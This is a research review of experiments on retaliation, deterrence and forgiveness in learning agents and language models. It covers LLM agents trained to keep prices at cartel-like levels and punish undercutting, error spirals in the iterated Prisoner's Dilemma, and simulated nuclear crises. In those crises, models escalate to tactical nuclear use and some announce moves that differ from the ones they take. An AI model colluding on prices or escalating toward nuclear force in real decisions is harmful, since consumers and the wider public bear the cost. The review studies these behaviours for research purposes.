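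A policy-gradient method can reinforce only what the agent tries. If the model does the same thing in all the games that GRPO compares, it learns nothing. The model could easily discover matching, because it only had to copy a number from its prompt, but the price needed for a war was not in the prompt. Making the war two or four times as advantageous did not help either, and in those runs the model stopped charging high prices altogether.

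Larger models may not solve this. Untrained versions of four larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, waged the war twice in 31,543 answers. Agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that can learn even when all the games in a group have the same result, did not learn to wage it either.

Q-learners that try every price did learn to answer cheating with a price war. In 49 of 50 runs, they answered at least a tenth of the cheats this way. But they needed 3 million periods of play, about thirty times as many as the language models had. When they played for a number of periods closer to the language models', only one in 50 started a price war at all, and it did so in at most 6 per cent of its answers to cheating.

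### Forcing agents to punish

If lack of practice was the problem, forced practice should help. Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to respond with price wars, which eventually made up 30 to 58 per cent of the responses it chose itself. The cheater then cheated 2.4 times per game instead of 6.8. When Tran and Yu forced the wars but left them out of the update, the model did not learn to start them. When they forced the same low price after periods without cheating, the model learned to charge that price unprovoked.

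The last column of the table shows the number of runs in which two copies kept prices high and made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable.

| Training | Runs | Learned the war | Kept prices high with a copy | Enforced high prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against tit-for-tat | 3 | not applicable | 3 | 0 |
| Against the cheater | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Against the cheater, with PPO | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Against the cheater, with forced wars | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
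| Against the cheater, Q-learners | 50 | 49 | 14 | 10 |

Forced price wars taught the model to punish the cheater but seldom to deter a copy of itself. In three of the four runs, the model waged war only in situations like those it had practised, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a game. Copies of the model settled at 2.00, a price the cheater never charged, and when one copy cut that price by 10 per cent, the other only matched the cut. In the fourth run, the copies waged war over cuts from 2.00 too, and every cut that Tran and Yu tested lost money.

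Being ready for a price war could also lead to one. In one run with fewer forced wars (3 in every 100 answers), the copies gradually lowered their prices until they were in a price war in all 40 test markets, and a price reached zero in 38 of them. For deterrence to be stable, an agent must therefore learn when to punish and when to stop, as well as how to punish harshly.

Holding back is easier to learn than deterring others. An agent can learn about retaliation from its own attacks, which it tries often if they bring an immediate gain. To learn a punishment that lowers its own immediate reward, it has to be attacked, try the punishment, and keep playing long enough to benefit when the attacks stop. Early in training, the opponent may be acting almost at random. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out that this leaves no scope for punishment. Later, when the agents explore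 less, attacks and punishments may both be too rare to learn from.

Successful deterrence gives an agent even less practice at retaliating, because nobody attacks it. In the Hawk-Dove game, doves can drift into a population of retaliators for much the same reason. Opponents that keep attacking, like some in a mixed pool, would provide practice, but the experiments with the cheater suggest that the agent may still settle for whichever response loses it the least reward.

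These experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters and only two firms. Punishment also deterred the cheater only if the price was low enough to count as a price war. An opponent that cheated a little less after each mild punishment might have led the models towards stronger punishments.

### Written threats

An agent's words do not reliably predict whether it will retaliate. Tran and Yu also tested language models they had not trained in the market. Some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses, but none of them punished a forced price cut. In the trading game, Qwen3-8B agents that could message each other proposed acting together in about 80 per cent of their messages. No agent threatened the other or responded when the other traded more aggressively.

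The exception was GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and matched forced cuts in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight markets. Tran and Yu reconstructed one of those markets and kept the model's written plan to match cuts, but changed its goal so that only the current period's profit counted. Its response to forced cuts fell to 0.40, about what current profit alone would justify. GPT-5.2 therefore carried out its written threat only when future profits mattered, as a deterrence strategy would require.

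## Does retaliation contain mistakes or spread them?

An attack is least attractive when the victim is certain to hit back at once. But an agent that always hits back will also retaliate for accidents, because it can see what the other side did but not why. If the other side follows the same rule, one mistake starts a cycle of retaliation. An agent can avoid this by letting some defections pass, but that may tempt others to defect on purpose. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* finds a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit when players can misjudge each other's moves.

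Most of the research is about execution errors, in which an agent means to cooperate but defects, or the reverse, and both players see the actual move. Learning agents make similar errors whenever they explore.

### How one error spreads

Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move with a small probability ε in every round. A's move copies B's last move, which copied A's move before that. The moves therefore form two separate chains, one with A's moves in odd rounds and B's in even rounds, and the other with the rest. Each chain repeats the same move until an error flips it, then repeats the flipped move until the next error. In the long run, half the moves in each chain are cooperation and half are defection. The four possible outcomes of a round are then equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss,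 instead of the 3 points they would get from constant cooperation.

When two tit-for-tat players sometimes make mistakes, the probability that each cooperates falls towards one half, and the error rate affects only how long this takes. If the error rate is ε, the probability in round t is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ᵗ, which falls to 57 per cent by round 100 if ε is 1 per cent, and by round 1,000 if ε is 0.1 per cent. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) shows that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low error rates, and that some unconditional generosity can repair it without exposing the player to exploitation.

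Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the other player cooperates and forgives a defection with a fixed probability, here one third. The table shows a single error by A after mutual cooperation, and the moves that follow. Each cell gives A's move and then B's, with C for cooperate and D for defect. In the middle column, B retaliates and A forgives, both by chance.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
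|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A's error) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| 3 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

After one player defects by mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another error occurs. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperating, but if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting. Under generous tit-for-tat, each defection has a one in three chance of being the last, so an error leads to two retaliatory defections on average. Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation after only one round of mutual defection, because both players score poorly in that round and switch back together.

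### What forgiveness costs

The limit of one third comes from the payoffs. A player who defects once against generous tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gains 2 points immediately but loses 3 in the next round if the other player retaliates. If the probability of forgiveness is q, the expected loss is 3(1 − q). Assuming the next round counts as much as the current one, this offsets the gain only if q is at most 1/3. A player who always defects would average 1 + 4q points per round, which stays below the 3 points for mutual cooperation until q reaches 1/2, so occasional defection sets the stricter limit.

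The next table compares how well the strategies cope with errors and with a persistent defector in a long game.

| Strategy | Average of two copies with 1% errors | Average against always-defect, no errors | Always-defect's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |

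Generous tit-for-tat gives up a third of a point per round to a persistent defector, who would still do better by cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift is less safe. Against always-defect, it switches to cooperation after every round of mutual defection, so the defector alternates between earning 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the same as the payoff for mutual cooperation.

Errors break this tie in the defector's favour. With a 1 per cent error rate, a player who always defects against win-stay, lose-shift averages 2.985, while one who also plays win-stay, lose-shift averages 2.95. The defector has no mutual cooperation for errors to disrupt, so they lower its average only slightly.

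Even so, win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well in the evolutionary simulations in Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). One reason may be that errors help it identify unconditional cooperators. If it defects by accident and the other player keeps cooperating, it keeps earning 5 and so keeps defecting. Murase and Baek point out in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2020) that tit-for-tat cannot tell an unconditional cooperator from another tit-for-tat player, so unconditional cooperators can invade a tit-for-tat population.

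Win-stay, lose-shift also depends on simultaneous moves to repair a mistake. If two players using it take turns, an accidental defection sets off an endless pattern of two defections followed by one cooperation. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) favours a strategy that answers a defection with one defection and then tries cooperation again. This strategy still fails if cooperation is not valuable enough or if exploiters dominate the population.

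A longer memory can avoid much of the trade-off. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes a strategy that remembers two rounds. It normally plays tit-for-tat, but after its own mistake it temporarily does the opposite. Murase and Baek trace what happens when two players, A and B, both use this strategy and A defects by accident. In the next round both defect, then A cooperates while B defects, and after that both cooperate. Over the first three rounds A gets 5, 1 and 0 points and B gets 0, 1 and 5, so A has repaid what it gained. The strategy restores cooperation almost completely when errors are rare, and no opponent can outscore it in the long run. However, A has to know that it made the mistake. If B merely misperceives a cooperative move, A has nothing to make up for, and the strategy can correct such errors only if they are much rarer than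 execution errors.

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, players can only cooperate or defect, so a mistaken defection can provoke more defections but not more severe ones. Responses can vary in size if each side answers any harm with m times as much. If m is 0.8, an accident that does 1 unit of harm leads to a total of 5 units, including the first, before the exchange dies out. If m is above 1, each response does more harm than the last. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players choose any degree of cooperation between 0 and 1 and sometimes make mistakes. It found that limited retaliation could bring high payoffs despite the mistakes.

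### Inferring what the other side meant

Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random. An agent might do better by working out whether a defection was deliberate. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built agents that do this in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent knows the error rate ε but cannot observe the other's intention. It learns from experience how the other responds and chooses moves partly for their payoff and partly for what they would reveal.

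Let p be the probability, before the agent sees the move, that the other means to cooperate. After an observed defection, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it was an accident:

εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

The probability that a defection was an accident is above one half only if p is greater than 1 − ε. With 10 per cent errors and p = 0.907, it is 0.52. With 15 per cent errors and p = 0.761, it is only 0.36. Frequent accidents should make any given defection easier to excuse, but they also lower p, because the agent learns p from a history full of defections and retaliation.

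Agents that played copies of themselves planned five rounds ahead, so they also had to consider whether the other agent would keep intending to cooperate. The table gives the learned p after mutual cooperation, the probability p⁵ that the other agent intends to cooperate five times in a row, and the average points per round. For comparison, the last column gives the average for two generous tit-for-tat players.

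| Error rate | p | p⁵ | Inferring agents | Inferring agents that initially expect reciprocity | Generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 2.84 | 2.91 | 2.86 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.61 | 2.69 | 2.87 | 2.74 |
| 15% | 0.76 | 0.26 | 2.11 | 2.81 | 2.64 |

Mutual cooperation between the ordinary inferring agents fell from 62 per cent of rounds at a 10 per cent error rate to 26 per cent at a 15 per cent error rate. At the higher rate, they scored lower than a pair of tit-for-tat players, who average 2.25 at any error rate.

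Mahadew and Shock argue that the agents had not become worse at telling accidents from hostility. At all three error rates, an agent could excuse up to two defections in five rounds. Even with 15 per cent errors, a partner that meant to cooperate throughout would stay within that limit 97 per cent of the time, and a hostile one only 3 per cent of the time. But an unlucky run of accidents can still convince one agent that the other is hostile, and it then defects on purpose. The other correctly recognises the defection as deliberate and retaliates. Both learn to expect less cooperation, and accurate inference confirms that expectation because the hostility is now real.

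Tit-for-tat does not form beliefs, so an agent that wrongly retaliates against it cannot make it more suspicious. When the agent cooperates again, tit-for-tat does too, unless an error occurs. The agent's estimate of its partner stays more stable as a result, and there was no sudden collapse. But in shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to choose settings, mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat still fell as errors became more common, from 63 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent to 38 per cent at 15 and 24 per cent at 20.

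The agents' initial expectations made a large difference. With 15 per cent errors, agents that initially expected reciprocity cooperated with each other in 71 per cent of rounds, close to the 72 per cent possible if both always mean to cooperate. But this test paired copies of the same agent, and an agent that excuses nearly everything might also excuse an exploiter.

Slower learning also helped. With a 5 per cent error rate, agents that revised their model of the partner every five rounds achieved mutual cooperation 16 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for those that revised it every 50 rounds. Agents that revised more often gave too much weight to short runs of bad luck.

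The agents stopped cooperating with win-stay, lose-shift as soon as there were any errors, but their scores stayed high because they had learned to exploit that strategy by defecting, as expected from the broken tie.

These results come from small agents that knew the true error rate. Agents that infer one another's motives need not become hostile. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, such agents learned to distinguish fellow reciprocators from selfish players, and often identified the selfish players after just a few interactions.

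### Missed attacks and false alarms

A defender can err by letting a real attack pass or by retaliating for an attack that never happened. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) analyzes these errors with the methods used to evaluate medical tests. In the paper's model, four allied states vote on whether to retaliate. Each state votes independently and is more likely to vote yes after a real attack than after a false alarm.

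The table shows how the number of votes required changes the result. With good information, each state votes yes after 85 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of false alarms. With poor information, the figures are 60 and 20 per cent.

| Votes required | Good information: retaliation after an attack | Good information: retaliation after a false alarm | Poor information: retaliation after an attack | Poor information: retaliation after a false alarm |
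|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.9% | 18.5% | 97% | 59% |
| 2 of 4 | 99% | 1.4% | 82% | 18% |
| 3 of 4 | 89% | 0.05% | 48% | 3% |
| 4 of 4 | 52% | 0.001% | 13% | 0.2% |

Aambø chooses the number of required votes that gives the largest difference between the two rates, which is two in both cases here. He calls this majority rule, although two of four is only half. Under a two-vote rule, the allies retaliate after 92 per cent of attacks and 12 per cent of false alarms, averaged over 13 sets of probabilities. Equal votes do better on average than giving one state the whole decision, because states voting independently can correct one another's mistakes. Most of this benefit would disappear if the allies relied on the same faulty intelligence.

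Subtracting one rate from the other treats a missed attack and a false retaliation as equally important, which may be a poor guide to policy. In the model, an attacker gains B if nobody retaliates and loses C if the coalition does, so an attack is worthwhile only if the probability of retaliation is below B/(B + C). If B and C are equal, a 50 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter. When information is good, even a unanimity rule achieves that, and it produces about one false retaliation per 100,000 false alarms. Making retaliation more certain would add false retaliations without deterring this attacker any better.

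The rates also leave out how often attacks occur. If there are 100 false alarms for every real attack, the average two-vote rule produces about 13 unjustified retaliations for every justified one. Successful deterrence makes this ratio worse, because it reduces real attacks but not false alarms. Aambø's model stops after the coalition's decision, so it does not count any feud that a mistaken strike might start.

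### Do agents learn to forgive?

Forgiveness is hard to learn without mistakes. If two agents always return cooperation and never make errors, neither sees a defection, so its reward does not depend on how it would respond to one. Errors during training give agents practice responding to defection, but they can also teach an agent that its partners are unreliable.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give the clearest account of how forgiveness might develop. They simulated 2,500 learners that all played one another. Each learner's strategy consisted of two adjustable probabilities, reciprocity (the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates) and forgiveness (the chance of cooperating after the other player defects). A player who cooperated lost half a point and gave the other player 1 point. Limits on both probabilities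 prevented any player from being certain to cooperate or defect, which is equivalent to an error rate of 0.1 per cent. After each set of games, every learner changed its strategy in the direction that most increased its own average payoff.

With these payoffs, cooperating scores higher than defecting only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than 0.5. The random starting strategies had equal reciprocity and forgiveness on average, so cooperating did not score higher, and forgiveness collapsed.

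If the learners all learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. If their rates varied widely, the slower learners still had high reciprocity when forgiveness reached its minimum. They rewarded cooperation and punished defection, which made it worthwhile for others to reciprocate. Once reciprocity was common, forgiveness became advantageous, and it rose until the population approached generous tit-for-tat.

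Forgiveness settled at about one half, the most that these payoffs allow before defection becomes profitable. When some learners became too forgiving, others began to exploit them, and most of the population became stricter again. The final level therefore depended mainly on the payoffs and very little on how often accidents happened. When Wolfe and Plotkin displaced some of the strategies at random, populations with varied learning rates recovered in all 500 simulations, while those with a single learning rate never recovered.

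Retaliation came first and forgiveness much later, so a developer who stopped training too early could end up with unforgiving agents. In a large population, small random disturbances in learning could replace the variation in speed. Groups of ten had mixed results, and two learners on their own still ended in mutual defection, which is a further reason to doubt that self-play between two copies will teach forgiveness. But each learner's strategy consisted of only two numbers, and the learners calculated their incentives exactly, which large neural networks cannot do. Wolfe and Plotkin also did not compare training with and without errors.

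Q-learning provides some evidence that agents can learn to end a conflict through exploration. Bertrand and colleagues note that tit-for-tat is not a stable end point for self-play Q-learning in their setting, whereas always-defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are. Tit-for-tat is unstable because a learner patient enough to cooperate with it in the first place does better to forgive a tit-for-tat partner's accidental defection than to retaliate. Under the standard payoffs, retaliating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while forgiving earns 3 in every round. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs also ended their price wars quickly, though perhaps not because they had learned to forgive.

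The evidence on larger models is thin. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) has copies of the language model Gemma 3 12B play 30-round games in which 10 per cent of moves flip at random, but the games do not change the model's weights. Knight and colleagues evolved only one strategy with random errors. It tolerated a few defections, but one case is weak evidence. A proper test would train the same model with several error rates, against a pool that includes both reciprocators and exploiters. Researchers could then force a single defection to see how long the conflict lasts, and a series of defections to see whether the model still retaliates.

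## Do simulated crises show effects of training or of the game?

Simulated military crises give agents a range of moves from concession to nuclear war, which the Prisoner's Dilemma does not. They should be a good way to test whether agents learn to escalate, but nearly all the studies use language models whose training was already complete. Two student projects are among the few that trained agents inside a conflict game.

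### Agents trained in a conflict game

In *Teaching Machines to Deter*, an undergraduate thesis from the University of Nebraska at Omaha, Taylor (2026) trained two agents that could escalate, maintain the status quo or show restraint. The reward function penalized escalating and being the only vulnerable side, and it rewarded restraint. In most situations, both agents learned to maintain the status quo rather than escalate or show restraint.

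They learned by minimax-Q, a form of Q-learning for zero-sum games in which an agent rates each option by the worst result the opponent could cause. In a hypothetical game, escalating loses 1 point against maintaining and wins 3 against restraint, restraint loses 1 point against maintaining, and two agents making the same move get 0. The worst possible result is −1 for escalating, −3 for restraint and 0 for maintaining, so the agent maintains. If escalating instead won 1 point against maintaining, the worst results would be 0 for escalating and −1 for maintaining, so the same agent would escalate.

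Taylor concludes that patterns consistent with deterrence can arise from worst-case learning. The thesis shows that such learners find a cautious strategy when the rewards favour caution. But the agents may have avoided escalation because the game penalised it, whether or not the opponent retaliated. An experiment could test this by keeping the penalty for escalating and removing the opponent's ability to retaliate.

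*MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford course project by Wang and Soatto, used methods closer to those of large-scale self-play. Wang and Soatto simplified a RAND wargame about allocating scarce defence resources into a 20-turn contest between an attacker and a defender. Each side first practised against a rule-based opponent for 150 million steps, then trained against frozen earlier versions of the other side. When the reward was the game's own scoring, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations.

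Wang and Soatto then added either an extra penalty for bad outcomes or a cost for acting. The agents became passive, and many games ran out of time while both sides protected their scores. Wang and Soatto count this as failed training because they wanted decisive play. It is unclear from these results whether the passivity was a failure or a success at producing restraint, because the project measured wins, ratings and timeouts, not how severe the moves were, and the passive agents never became competent enough for a fair comparison.

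The attacking side also improved faster, gaining about 140 points on the Elo scale used in chess per 100 million training steps, while the defending side gained 77, and less steadily. Wang and Soatto suggest that an attacker can refine a few tactics, whereas a defender has to prepare for many. In other games, a similar gap in learning speed could leave defenders unable to punish attacks for part of their training, although here the defenders started from a higher rating.

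### Early simulations with language models

The first large simulation with language models dates from 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, one model at a time ran eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. Each nation chose from a fixed list of actions, and another language model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

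Other researchers varied the players and the format. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) let models describe their moves in their own words. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report that the models in the first study could be more aggressive than the experts, and that the models in the second changed their decisions when researchers reworded the prompt or ran the same one again. These models are several generations old, so the studies are now useful mainly for the questions they raised about method.

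### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports the most detailed simulation so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

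On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose one to take, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, including eight kinds of concession and ten kinds of nuclear threat or attack. Payne gave each option a score that the models did not see: 0 for returning to the starting positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 125 for the mildest nuclear signal, 450 for a first tactical strike and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

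The simulation also produced accidents. When a model chose a nuclear option, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an option one to three rungs higher. The program reported the accident to that model but showed its opponent only the harsher move. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21). Fewer games may have included an actual strike, because the count appears to include every game that reached level 450 or above, and the options at 850 and 950 are threats. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for threats of nuclear strikes.

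Three moves reached full nuclear war, the top of the ladder. Gemini chose one of them. The other two resulted from accidents that escalated GPT-5.2's chosen moves, a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. The second accident raised the move by three rungs, the most the rules allowed. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, but it chose moves close enough to the top for an accident to take it there.

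No model made a concession. The mildest move any of them chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of moves. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give way.

The rules offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. A concession lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning to leaders that backing down would make their allies defect, and another included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Each side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so the contest was close to zero-sum apart from the damage that fighting did to both armies, and mutual restraint brought little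 reward.

### Threats and their effects

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear moves that were followed by another turn, and after 27 per cent of the 285 explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Carrying out threats made little immediate difference. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of these warnings and often failed to act on them, while Claude issued 34 and its actions matched them more closely. Opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's warnings and 29 per cent of Claude's.

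These percentages do not show that threats backfired. Opponents may also de-escalate when nobody has threatened them, and models may have issued threats mostly when the crisis was already getting worse. Measuring the effect of a threat would require replaying the same moment without it, as Tran and Yu did with their forced price cuts.

The models' reputations affected how opponents treated them. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was consistently restrained, and opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. It lost territory much as an unconditional cooperator loses points. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but at middle levels it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents had a record of its recent signals and actions but did not adjust.

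### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline would win. Half of those 12 ended well before the deadline because one side gained enough territory for an outright victory. The table gives each model's record against the other two and the average level of its moves on Payne's scale.

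| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Average level, no deadline | Average level, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved much differently when games had a deadline. It reached level 450 in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. In one scenario, the side with more territory on turn 15 would win a mining concession outright. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", and launched a tactical nuclear strike, which won it the game.

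A known last turn has the same effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where nobody can punish a defection in the final round. On this reading, GPT-5.2 had held back partly because its opponent could retaliate, and it stopped holding back when retaliation was no longer possible. Gemini's defections in Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest games fit this reading too. But the deadline also made defeat certain if GPT-5.2 did nothing. And GPT-5.2 had earlier stayed restrained while losing one open-ended game after another, which looks more like habit or preference than deterrence.

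Payne suspects that the restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. He argues that this training sets a high threshold for escalation, which enough pressure can overcome. As evidence, he notes that GPT-5.2 tried to limit the damage even under a deadline, for instance by restricting its strikes to military targets. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation against the details of the model's training.

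The scenarios with deadlines also differed in subject from those without. They included an imminent enemy first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, while the others were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the subject. But he reports that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in the first-strike scenario when the deadline was not enforced, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered. Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects more cleanly.

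### Matches between copies

The three matches between copies look most like self-play:

| Match | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 against itself | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against itself | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash against itself | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The first nuclear move could fall short of a strike. GPT-5.2's copies played to the 40-turn limit and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Claude's copies had only reached nuclear signalling and posturing when one of them jumped to a campaign of tactical strikes on turn 5.

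Claude's copies regarded each other's threats as highly credible, and Payne argues that this made them more aggressive instead of deterring them. But GPT-5.2's copies found each other equally credible and avoided war, so credibility alone cannot explain the difference. The scenarios also differed. Claude's copies played a rising power against a declining one, GPT-5.2's played a test of alliance leadership, and Gemini's had a deadline. With only one game per model, a single unlucky turn could have changed the result.

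A fairer comparison holds the scenario fixed. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 stopped at level 125 when playing against itself. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 in 19 turns, and Claude and Gemini reached 850 in 16. The rules and stakes were the same, so unless the difference was chance, the players must account for much of it.

### Dispositions from training text

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that language models escalate because of the strategic writing they are trained on. In the classic works on nuclear strategy, Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and others analyse threats and resolve at length but write much less about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would. Their private doubts rarely appear in the public texts that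 models learn from.

The idea that the training texts are to blame is older than Payne's study. The Decoder reports that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, one of the researchers behind the 2024 simulation of eight nations, also holds this view. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she said, referring to the American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

An experiment with languages offers some indirect support. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put models in charge of the only nuclear power in a contest between two fictional nations. The first nine rounds followed a script of rising tension, and the model decided only the tenth and last. A nuclear launch would eliminate the opponent. Only the language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

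The game was the same in both languages, so it cannot explain the difference. Japanese texts about nuclear weapons might contain stronger opposition to their use, which would fit Panda and Reddie's argument. But the models may also follow instructions differently in Japanese, or their developers may have trained them less in that language.

The argument from texts also doesn't easily explain why models differ so much. Developers draw on many of the same public sources, and GPT-5.2 must have learned from Schelling and Kahn too, yet its copies played 40 turns without firing a shot. Later training could explain the difference, but then the strategic literature would be only part of the cause. Panda and Reddie present their account only as plausible. Researchers could test it directly by training otherwise identical models on texts with more or less material about de-escalation, then running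 them through the same crises.

### Objectives and menus

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the game, rather than training, produces escalation. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had language models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations.

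In the third version, League and Dawson gave Red an objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. Giving Red more weapons had not led to war. They conclude that escalation may depend on the objectives players are given, not on a general tendency in the models.

They ran each version only a few times and say that this cannot settle the matter. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the missing objectives and the missing menu, and they do not know which mattered. If Red still described its moves freely in the third version, as their account implies, then models can use nuclear weapons without a menu that lists nuclear options.

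An objective also does not fully explain how a player pursues it. Red's instructions set a goal but did not specify how much loss to accept in reaching it. Another player with the same instructions might have pressed the claim through sanctions or accepted a partial settlement. Red's willingness to use nuclear weapons over a border therefore reflects the model as well as the game. Measuring how much each contributes would require giving the same objective to several models, and preferably to human players too.

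Larger experiments also find effects of both training and the game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) recorded more than 108,000 actions in a simulated dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. Escalation varied between models and fell sharply when the framing emphasised norms. However, the paper defined escalation broadly, including harsh rhetoric and economic pressure.

When players in a wargame can move freely, someone has to decide what each move leads to. If this adjudicator is also a language model, the assumptions about war built into it may shape the outcome as much as the players' choices do. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and classified them partly by how much freedom players and adjudicators had. They warn that military organisations have already begun to use language models in open-ended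 wargames, and they call for more research on the safety of such systems and on how to explain their decisions.

### Single decisions and whole games

In December 2026, Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, released a test that comes closer to isolating what models tend to do. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and gave them to eight models, five times per prompt. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear force.

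Every model chose nuclear force in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats and nuclear force together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. GPT-5.2, which reached level 450 in every one of Payne's deadline games, almost never recommended a nuclear attack here.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a game consists of many decisions. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games that long would include at least one. In Payne's games, 28 moves at level 450 or above, or 4 per cent of all moves, were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the share would be about 11 per cent.

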